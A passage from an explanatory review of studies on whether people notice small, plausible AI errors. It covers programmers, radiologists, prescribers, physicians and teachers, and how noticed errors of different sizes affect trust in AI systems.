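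Participants in the larger experiment took an average of 97 seconds when they accepted a wrong assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one. These times don't include repair, so they are better evidence than the task times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment that catching near-miss errors takes longer. But programmers may also spend longer because they have already spotted a possible error.

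Adding an AI-written comment to explain the assertion did not help people judge it, even when the comment was accurate. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required seemed to make people less accurate. People judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with these comments, compared with 62.7% without any comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99). The difference in accuracy between incomplete comments and no comment was not statistically significant, and the difference between incomplete and accurate comments was only modestly significant.

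Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy in this study, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their participants had to devise their own tests, which may take more skill than judging a single line. The difference between the two studies could also be due to chance, as there were only 13 people in the beginner and advanced groups.

### Wrong suggestions in code completion

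Many programmers use AI in smaller steps, with a tool that suggests the next line as they type and inserts it if they press Tab. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such a tool, called Clover, which occasionally suggested a wrong line as an "attention check". A student who needed "count++", which adds one to a counter, might see "count--", which subtracts one. The researchers analysed data from 55 students in a university programming course, who did not know about the checks in advance.

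Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Some of this correlation is automatic, because the wrong lines count towards both figures. A student who accepts every suggestion, for example, fails every attention check. The researchers would need to compare how often each student accepted right and wrong lines to find out whether students could tell them apart.

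Students who spent longer looking at suggestions before acting failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline for 55 people. Failing the checks had little to do with how well the finished program worked (−0.17). A student can accept a wrong line and correct it after running the program. Hutchison and colleagues counted a line as rejected if the student edited it immediately after accepting it, so someone who accepted "count--" and changed it straight to "count++" passed the check. On average, students edited a line immediately about as often as they accepted one unchanged. Acceptance in a log therefore doesn't always mean that someone believed the suggestion was right.

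### The effort of checking

Checking AI output takes effort, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure in *When Help Hurts*. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants did three Python tasks with different ways of using the same AI model, and also worked without AI. They generally worked faster and more accurately with AI and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and a measure of "verification load" partly accounted for the increase. The researchers calculated this load from failures, pauses, rewritten code, switching and the time before a program first compiled.

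That measure counts pauses as load, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent more time without typing when they fixed a silent defect. Both can be right, because careful checking takes effort. But a tool designed only to lower the measured load might also discourage the pauses in which people find faults.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased the workload of both experienced and inexperienced programmers. It suggests this is because developers still have to understand the code and must also compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. These results don't show that tired people miss more near-miss errors. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more faults in the second half of their session, though the benefit of seeing their earlier results may have outweighed any fatigue.

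### Code that carries an AI label

Knowing that an AI wrote the code might prompt people to inspect it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a part with the label and others saw the same part without it, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

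An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each part of the code and how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading. Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line part when it was labelled. The length of the jumps did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants did not use the extra time to read labelled code more thoroughly.

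That conclusion depends on taking the length of jumps as a measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads the same lines twice, with jumps of the same length, may well notice more the second time. The label also included the instructions supposedly given to the AI tool. In their review, 14 participants used these instructions, and some went back and forth to check whether the code matched them. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the instructions. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more.

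Other results on labels are mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers searched and verified more, and repaired the code better, when they knew it was machine-generated. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers' ratings depended on the supposed author's seniority but not on whether the author had used AI. People surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) did not report using a wider range of checks for complicated AI-written code than for human-written code, but they reported relying less on trust and explanations for the AI-written code. The survey did not measure how many faults they found.

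Labelling code as AI-written can also redirect a reviewer's attention instead of increasing it. A test manager in Khojah and colleagues' study expected AI code to have fewer logical errors than human code but more quality problems, such as poor readability. A reviewer who acts on that belief could spend longer on AI-written code and still be less likely to notice a "<=" that should be "<". The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all knew that an AI agent had written the code, but they still left 43 of the 71 silent defects unfixed.

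## Do professionals catch small AI errors in their own field?

The more skilled programmers seemed to fix more of the hidden faults, but they had rated their own skill. Researchers have also given wrong advice to doctors and teachers, who have formal training and often years of practice. The advice came from an AI system or appeared to. Most of these experiments did not compare small errors with large ones, so they are better evidence of how often professionals follow wrong advice in their own field than of whether they miss small errors more often than large ones.

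### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Its main categories run from 1 for a normal image to 5 for one that strongly suggests cancer, and the rating helps determine what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had set themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

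The table shows how often each group gave the correct rating. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
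| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, and the most experienced correctly rated five or six. These counts combine all 12 wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether radiologists were more likely to accept a rating that was one category off than one that was further off.

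The inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. People with so little confidence in their own judgment have an obvious reason to defer to the AI when they disagree with it, which would be accommodation. But some of them may never have formed an opinion of their own, and they would have given the same ratings.

If the correct suggestions helped, the drop in accuracy also overstates the harm done by the wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without the system, so there is no baseline for unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included such a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below it. Sánchez adds that the system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was wrong far more often than those in clinical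 use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment, which shares three authors with this one and specifies how far off the suggestions were. In it, 92 radiologists rated the left and right breast in 15 mammograms. Of the 30 AI suggestions, 22 were correct, six were one category off and two were two categories off. The researchers kept large errors rare because they thought frequent ones would make people ignore the system. The radiologists saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button, which they did for 84% of the mammograms.

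Radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Most of the wrong suggestions were only one category off, so the results are fairly direct evidence that radiologists often accept small errors.

It is less clear how the radiologists treated the larger errors. On average, their ratings were furthest from the truth when the suggestion was two categories off, but this does not show that they accepted large errors as readily as small ones, because the average depends on both how many people follow a suggestion and how wrong it is. Suppose 80% of radiologists follow a suggestion that is one category off and the rest give the correct rating. The average error is 0.8 categories. If only 40% follow a suggestion that is two categories off, the average error is also 0.8. If between 40% and 80% follow it, the average error is higher,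 even though more radiologists reject the larger error than the smaller one.

Radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. When they departed from the AI's suggestion, their own rating was wrong 70% of the time, because most of the suggestions had been right. A radiologist who overrules the system more often may need less evidence to call it wrong, and be no better at telling its wrong suggestions from its right ones.

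### Cancers overlooked and suspicions dropped

AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to point something out. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the prompts. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, this one compared readers' performance with and without AI. However, it was small, and its cases included an unusually large number of AI errors.

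An eye tracker showed that the mammogram readers looked less often and more briefly when the AI had failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that many of them overlooked the cancer rather than noticing it and dismissing their doubts.

Other radiologists noticed something suspicious and then changed their minds. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two readers assessed each examination before seeing the AI's information and could revise their verdict afterwards. The first reader changed 66 verdicts from positive to negative and two the other way. The second changed 102 to negative and four to positive. Of the changes to negative, 64 by the first reader and 97 by the second concerned images they had initially placed in category 3, the middle of the scale. The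 woman had cancer in 39% of those 64 cases and 30% of those 97.

This is close to accommodation, because the readers had recorded a doubt about the image and then deferred to the AI. Deferring was not necessarily careless, since most of the suspicions they dropped were false alarms.

Wrong AI information led radiologists to reverse a positive verdict more often when the signs of cancer were subtle, such as a difference in density between the two breasts, than when they were more obvious, such as microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). The AI made the same error in both situations: it missed a cancer. Whether a radiologist rejects such an error seems to depend partly on how strong the evidence against it is, not just on how wrong the AI is.

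### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of medicines. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when these alerts are wrong. The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees, close to prescribing for real patients but with little experience. The alerts came from a simulated system, not a modern AI model.

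Each student worked through nine written cases, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. In some cases the system flagged the dangerous medicine, and in others it missed that medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students knew that the remaining cases had no alerts.

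| What students did | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, but when the system failed to flag a danger, students missed it far more often than they did with no system. They also left out the safe medicine in almost two thirds of the cases with a false alert. The students had a standard drug reference on screen, and the researchers had told them to check it every time and follow it if it disagreed with an alert.

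We can use these percentages to separate the students' suspicion from their sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell dangerous medicines from safe ones. Without alerts, d′ was about 1.5. It was about 1.0 for dangerous medicines with a correct alert versus safe ones with a false alert, and about 0.8 for dangerous medicines the system missed versus safe ones it rightly left alone. An alert made students much more suspicious of any medicine, and the lack of one made them less suspicious. They also seem to have become somewhat worse at judging the medicines for themselves. The d′ values are rough because they pool different students and cases.

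Students who overruled a false alert often said they had consulted the reference. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". But checking may not always be enough. Lyell and colleagues cite the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which a few students opened all the readings they needed and still followed wrong advice, which is known as "looking but not seeing". Lyell and colleagues' own results are about what the students prescribed, so they can't show how many looked up a medicine but failed to take in what they read.

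Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines changed how often students followed incorrect alerts. But the long lists may not have been much harder, since students working without alerts missed about as many dangers in them as in the short ones.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A chatbot can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent reasoning, unlike a short alert or BI-RADS rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

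The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, and all the physicians could also use conventional sources.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses and reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% when half were faulty. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, accuracy on those cases would have been about 29 percentage points lower, but participants would still have diagnosed most of them correctly.

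Sánchez notes that the trial had no group without AI training. The trial shows that the training did not prevent harm, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The results also pool the seeded errors, so they don't show whether physicians were more easily misled by a diagnosis close to the right one.

Physicians may recognise that an AI answer is poor and still not find a better one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested how misleading answers from a model affected physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases. After such an answer, their second attempt was often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. But they tended to rate misleading answers as neutral or bad, so many evidently did not believe them. A physician who rejected a misleading answer but kept an earlier wrong diagnosis would also show no improvement. The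 estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for the main result is 46, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to almost 5,900.

Physicians don't always benefit when the model is right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or may have prompted the model badly, but did not test either explanation. If dismissal was the cause, telling physicians to trust AI less would make that problem worse.

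Sánchez suggests that both kinds of mistake may occur because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who struggles with the case will also struggle to judge the model's answer. When an AI system marks a spot on an image, by contrast, a doctor can check it by looking at the spot. The trial did not test Sánchez's explanation, but it would account for why a model that outperforms its users may not help them much.

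### Wrong grades with an AI label

Professionals also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece, in which the label mattered for one type of error.

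Each teacher saw a student's exercise and a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version, four were correct, so a fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so a fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

The error was blatant, because anyone could work out the fair grade from the list, but teachers still did not fully correct it. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be 3 points away from the fair grade. Teachers who saw the harsh grade ended up 1.38 points away on average when it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labeled as an AI system's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of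 the gap with the human label. For the lenient grade, the average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measured teachers' willingness to overrule a grade more than their ability to spot a wrong one. Some teachers may have seen that four correct answers out of five make 8 and still preferred a lower grade. In their comments, teachers said that grading should take account of things like illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, so they may not have accepted that a fair grade is just a count of correct answers. That could explain why they fell short of the fair grade under either label, but not why the AI label made a difference, since the researchers assigned the labels at random.

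Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI system, but the evidence is weak. Teachers considered the AI grader less able than the human one in both versions, although by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. They also answered these questions after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

According to Goulas and colleagues, experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtler ones. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. A teacher who sees a wrong grade and lets it stand is deferring, while one who overlooks a subtle mistake in an AI-written lesson hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Someone could be prone to one of these failures and not the other.

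### Errors found at work

In ordinary work, an error enters the record only if somebody finds it, and some errors are much cheaper to find than others.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a filing cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the other side's lawyers reported that they could not find them. An invented case may look ordinary, but anyone can expose it by searching a legal database. If an AI system cites a real case but misdescribes what the court decided, the same search will find the case and seem to confirm the citation. Someone has to read the decision and compare it with the filing to catch the error.

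Records of AI errors in court will therefore overrepresent invented cases relative to misdescribed ones. Suppose a set of filings includes 100 invented cases and 300 misdescribed ones, and people catch 80% of the invented cases and 10% of the misdescribed ones. The record will show 80 invented cases and 30 misdescribed ones, so invented cases will make up 73% of the recorded errors but only 25% of all the errors. Someone relying on the record would conclude that AI systems mostly make errors that a quick search can catch.

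Small errors come to light when experts can check them without outside evidence. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts over a sign error. A sign error can be as small as a plus in place of a minus, but it can invalidate everything that depends on it. A trained reader can find it by working through the argument line by line. Others of the 722 manuscripts may also contain errors, because a day is not long enough to read them all closely.

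Legal claims and complaints capture only some errors, in another way. Sánchez reports that the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. An error can appear in such records only if it harmed someone and that person or their lawyer connected the harm with AI. The records therefore leave out errors that a doctor corrected before they caused harm.

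An audit avoids much of this bias because researchers check every case against a known outcome, including those nobody complained about. Hundreds of American hospitals used a computer model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated the model independently. Sánchez describes an audit of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them was well placed to notice how often the model failed.

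*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in about a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. This suggests that clinicians rejected the other three quarters, a much better result than in the mammography experiments. But the tasks are too different to compare directly, and neither figure measures how people would respond to a chatbot.

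### Does expertise help more with blatant errors?

Expertise usually helps professionals resist wrong advice, but how much it helps varies widely. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, compared with 37 points for the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between radiologists with more and less experience of mammograms. More than half of their participants read fewer than ten a week, so the study may have included too few mammogram specialists to detect one.

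AI errors can still mislead experts in difficult cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which pathologists followed an AI assistant's wrong suggestions on hard cases, even though the assistant improved their performance overall. In another study it describes, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

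The clearest benefit of training appeared in an experiment with very large errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey 15 written descriptions of breast images. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a description that pointed to cancer might come with a low risk estimate. The trainees recommended what to do next and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5.

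| Trainees | Right recommendation, right estimate | Right recommendation, wrong estimate | Confidence in right estimate | Confidence in wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The wrong estimates had almost no effect on the advanced trainees' recommendations. Their median confidence dropped from 5 to 1, so they evidently recognised most of the errors. The early-stage trainees' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3. They seem to have somewhat doubted the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. When the description pointed to cancer and the AI's estimate did not, only 48% of their recommendations were right, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

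Together with Dratsch and colleagues' results, this might suggest that expertise protects people almost completely from blatant errors but only partly from smaller ones, though the two experiments also differ in other ways. The Turkish trainees read descriptions that already put the important findings into words, so they never had to spot a faint sign in an image. ChatGPT had also written the descriptions to fit a particular diagnosis, which may have made them clearer than real cases. Each group had only ten trainees, so the advanced group's near-perfect resistance could partly reflect who happened to take part.

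There is better evidence that experts catch larger errors more easily. In *EduPanel*, experts flagged planted ratings that were 4 points off almost twice as often as those that were 2 points off. The experiment doesn't show what their expertise added, because no novices judged the same ratings for comparison.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They included errors of two sizes and radiologists of varied experience, but only two of the errors were of the larger size. A proper test would give novices and experts the same near-miss errors, blatant errors and correct outputs. The blatant errors would also have to be hard enough that some novices missed them, because otherwise experts could not do better than novices at catching them.

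How much better experts do than novices in a study would depend on who decides which errors are near misses. An error that is a near miss to a novice can be obvious to an expert, as seems to happen in the Moses illusion. A wrong dose that looks reasonable to a student may look absurd to a pharmacist. Experts will probably catch many more errors than novices if researchers choose ones that seem plausible to ordinary readers. Their advantage should shrink if the errors seem plausible to specialists, such as a mammogram rating that is one category off, because specialists themselves find it hard to say which rating is right.

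## Once a small error is noticed, do users trust the AI less?

In principle, a small, plausible error should make people more careful than its size suggests, because it shows that the system can be wrong while looking right. That casts doubt on every other answer that looks right. Someone who catches a chatbot giving a date that is a year out has good reason to recheck its other dates. If a system made only blatant errors, people could use it fairly safely because they would notice them.

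Two ideas from psychology also predict that even small errors reduce trust. One is that people expect machines to be perfect, so any visible error disappoints them. The other is that the step from perfect to slightly wrong bothers people more than an equal step from wrong to very wrong. Both ideas concern trust, not how carefully people check the AI's answers. Someone who trusts an AI less may check it more carefully or stop using it.

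### Expecting machines to be perfect

Several writers on forecasting have suggested that people avoid algorithms because they want perfect forecasts, but Dietvorst and colleagues point out that these explanations rested mostly on anecdotes. In their own five experiments, participants forecast either how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Many saw 10 or 15 forecasts alongside the true outcomes before choosing whose forecasts would decide their bonus.

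In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the statistical model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6.0. They also greatly overestimated themselves, predicting 16.7 exact answers when people got 2.2.

Participants who saw both their own forecasts and the model's expected about half as many perfect forecasts as participants who saw none, with estimates of 15.8 for the model and 8.6 for themselves. Their confidence, however, was not lower by the same proportion for both. The table compares the two groups' confidence on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot").

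| Experiment | Confidence in model: saw none | Confidence in model: saw both | Confidence in human: saw none | Confidence in human: saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| States, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| States, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Seeing the model's forecasts significantly lowered participants' confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered their confidence in the human in only one. Yet the human's errors were larger than the model's, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and 90–97% in forecasts about states.

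The desire for a perfect forecast doesn't fully explain this. Even participants who were unlikely to choose the model thought it had a better chance than a person of making a perfect forecast. Among people in the largest experiment who believed this, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to see a mistake as a sign of a bad forecaster when a model makes it than when a person does. Their participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this might be more forgiving of a person's error because they expect the person to improve, while seeing a model's error as a permanent flaw.

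These experiments show that seeing an error can reduce people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. They don't show that a small error reduces trust as much as a large one, because nobody varied the size of the model's errors. Those errors also weren't especially small. For the students, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average. Later experiments found no aversion when the reported error was small.

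### Diminishing sensitivity to error

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, a pattern they call diminishing sensitivity. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, gives the example that people see a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than between forecasts off by 10 and 12.

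Suppose, for illustration, that a person's disappointment equals the square root of the error. The first unit of error then adds 1 to the disappointment, the fifth adds 0.24 and the fifteenth adds 0.13. Such a person can prefer a forecaster who is worse on average:

| Invented forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Always off by 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Human | Perfect half the time, otherwise off by 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

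The algorithm is more accurate than the human but never perfect. The human sometimes makes large errors, but these disappoint people less than their size would suggest.

Chicago Booth reports that participants would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to others with the same average performance. As a task became less predictable, they increasingly chose their own forecasts over those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another study by Dietvorst, also described by Chicago Booth, participants stuck with human forecasts when they learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, although they believed it would do better.

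This explanation does not fit well with the 2015 experiments, in which people avoided a model that they thought was more likely than themselves to be perfect. People may react this way both because they want near-perfect answers and because they are especially intolerant of machine errors.

Under diminishing sensitivity, a blatant error should still reduce trust more than a near-miss error, but the near-miss should reduce it more than its size alone would suggest. In the square-root example, an error of 1 causes a disappointment of 1 and an error of 9 causes a disappointment of 3. The smaller error is a ninth the size of the larger one but causes a third as much disappointment.

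### Slightly wrong and badly wrong explanations from a car

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, compared small and large errors, both easy to notice. They made videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained what it was doing and why, both aloud and on its dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The slightly wrong one mentioned a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The badly wrong one also misdescribed the car's action, saying it was merging right when it was slowing down.

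The 232 participants, mostly young adults, each saw nine driving scenes in all three versions. The car drove identically in each version. After every video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rely on the car or take control. The drops in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Response | Accurate | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong | First drop | Second drop |
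|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 | 3.25 | 0.93 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 | 1.48 | 0.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% | 12.2 points | 8.3 points |

The first drop is larger than the second on every measure, as diminishing sensitivity would predict. The first error, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, accounted for about 60% of the total loss of comfort and 78% of the total loss of satisfaction. But there is no common scale for how wrong the explanations were, so we can't tell whether the two steps were equally large. Few people wanted to rely on the car even when its explanations were right, so reliance had little room to drop a second time.

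Participants also became less confident in the car's driving, although only its explanations had changed. They may have reasoned that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist doesn't perceive the road accurately. A small error in an AI system's statements can evidently damage trust in its actions.

The drop in ratings depended on how serious the error's consequences would have been, as well as on how much of the explanation was wrong. Kaufman and colleagues divided the badly wrong explanations by whether the car would have crashed if it had done what it announced. Explanations that implied a crash lowered satisfaction and confidence by about another half point. A chatbot's misplaced decimal point might therefore reduce trust more in a drug dose than in a recipe, if the reader notices it and understands the danger.

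The loss of trust does not seem to have spread to self-driving cars in general. Participants answered questions about their trust in such cars before and after the session, and their answers generally did not change, even though each had been given 18 faulty explanations. The exception was that they felt less able to understand why the cars make their decisions. Programmers' alertness after a visible code failure seemed to fade quickly, although the evidence for that is weaker.

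### Near and far misses by a parenting chatbot

The badly wrong explanations contained more errors than the slightly wrong ones. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared answers that were equally useless but differed in how far they strayed from what the user had asked. The experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData that tried to match each user's question to an answer staff had already vetted. When it failed, it usually gave a sound answer to a different question.

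The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations and chose five pairs. In each pair, two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but thought a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey gave one user advice on where in the car to install a seat and gave the other advice on brands of baby food, which parents thought was the less reasonable mistake.

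In the main experiment, 905 parents and prospective parents read three useful answers and then two useless ones. Both useless answers were of the more reasonable kind for about half of the participants and of the less reasonable kind for the rest. After each conversation, participants rated their trust in the chatbot and estimated the chance that it would answer a random parenting question correctly. At the end, they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles.

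| Outcome | After more reasonable mistakes | After less reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Both kinds of mistake lowered trust, but the less reasonable ones lowered it 75% more. They also lowered the estimated chance of a correct answer 80% more. The figures for later use come from only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, so they are much less certain than the ratings.

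This is strong evidence that a noticed error lowers trust less when it is closer to the right answer. It also fits the pattern in the driving study, where the less reasonable mistakes lowered trust 1.75 times as much as the more reasonable ones, so most of the loss came from being wrong at all. With Dewey, however, even the smaller error was large, because it turned a useful answer into a useless one. An answer that recommended a good car seat but got its price slightly wrong might have lowered trust in Dewey far less.

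The two users in each pair had worded their questions differently, which complicates the comparison. A vague question can make a misunderstanding look more reasonable, so participants may have blamed the user as well as the chatbot. That would still be a charitable judgment of the AI, but it would depend less on how close the answer was to the right one.

### Errors on easy tasks

A parent may lose trust in a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food because no competent person would make that mistake. For the same reason, people can find even a small error alarming when the task is easy. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be off by only one, but almost any adult could count them correctly.

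Dreyfuss and Raux model this reasoning as people judging ability from successes and failures. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The following figures are invented, and in each case the observer at first considers the performer equally likely to be able or weak.

| Failure | Able performer fails | Weak performer fails | Chance that the performer is weak, after one failure |
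|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, human performer | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| Hard question, human performer | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Either question, AI whose failures ignore human difficulty | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The last column is the weak performer's failure rate divided by the sum of the two rates. When a person fails an easy task, that is much stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. If an AI's failures are unrelated to what humans find hard, both failures are equally strong evidence, so an observer who judges the AI like a person will be too harsh about the easy task and too lenient about the hard one.

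Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people make this mistake, using 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, solved 82% of them, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it right. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the link was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's success. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Anthis and colleagues cite a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants considered a predictive model less accurate if it failed on tasks described as "easy" than if it failed on "difficult" or "impossible" ones.

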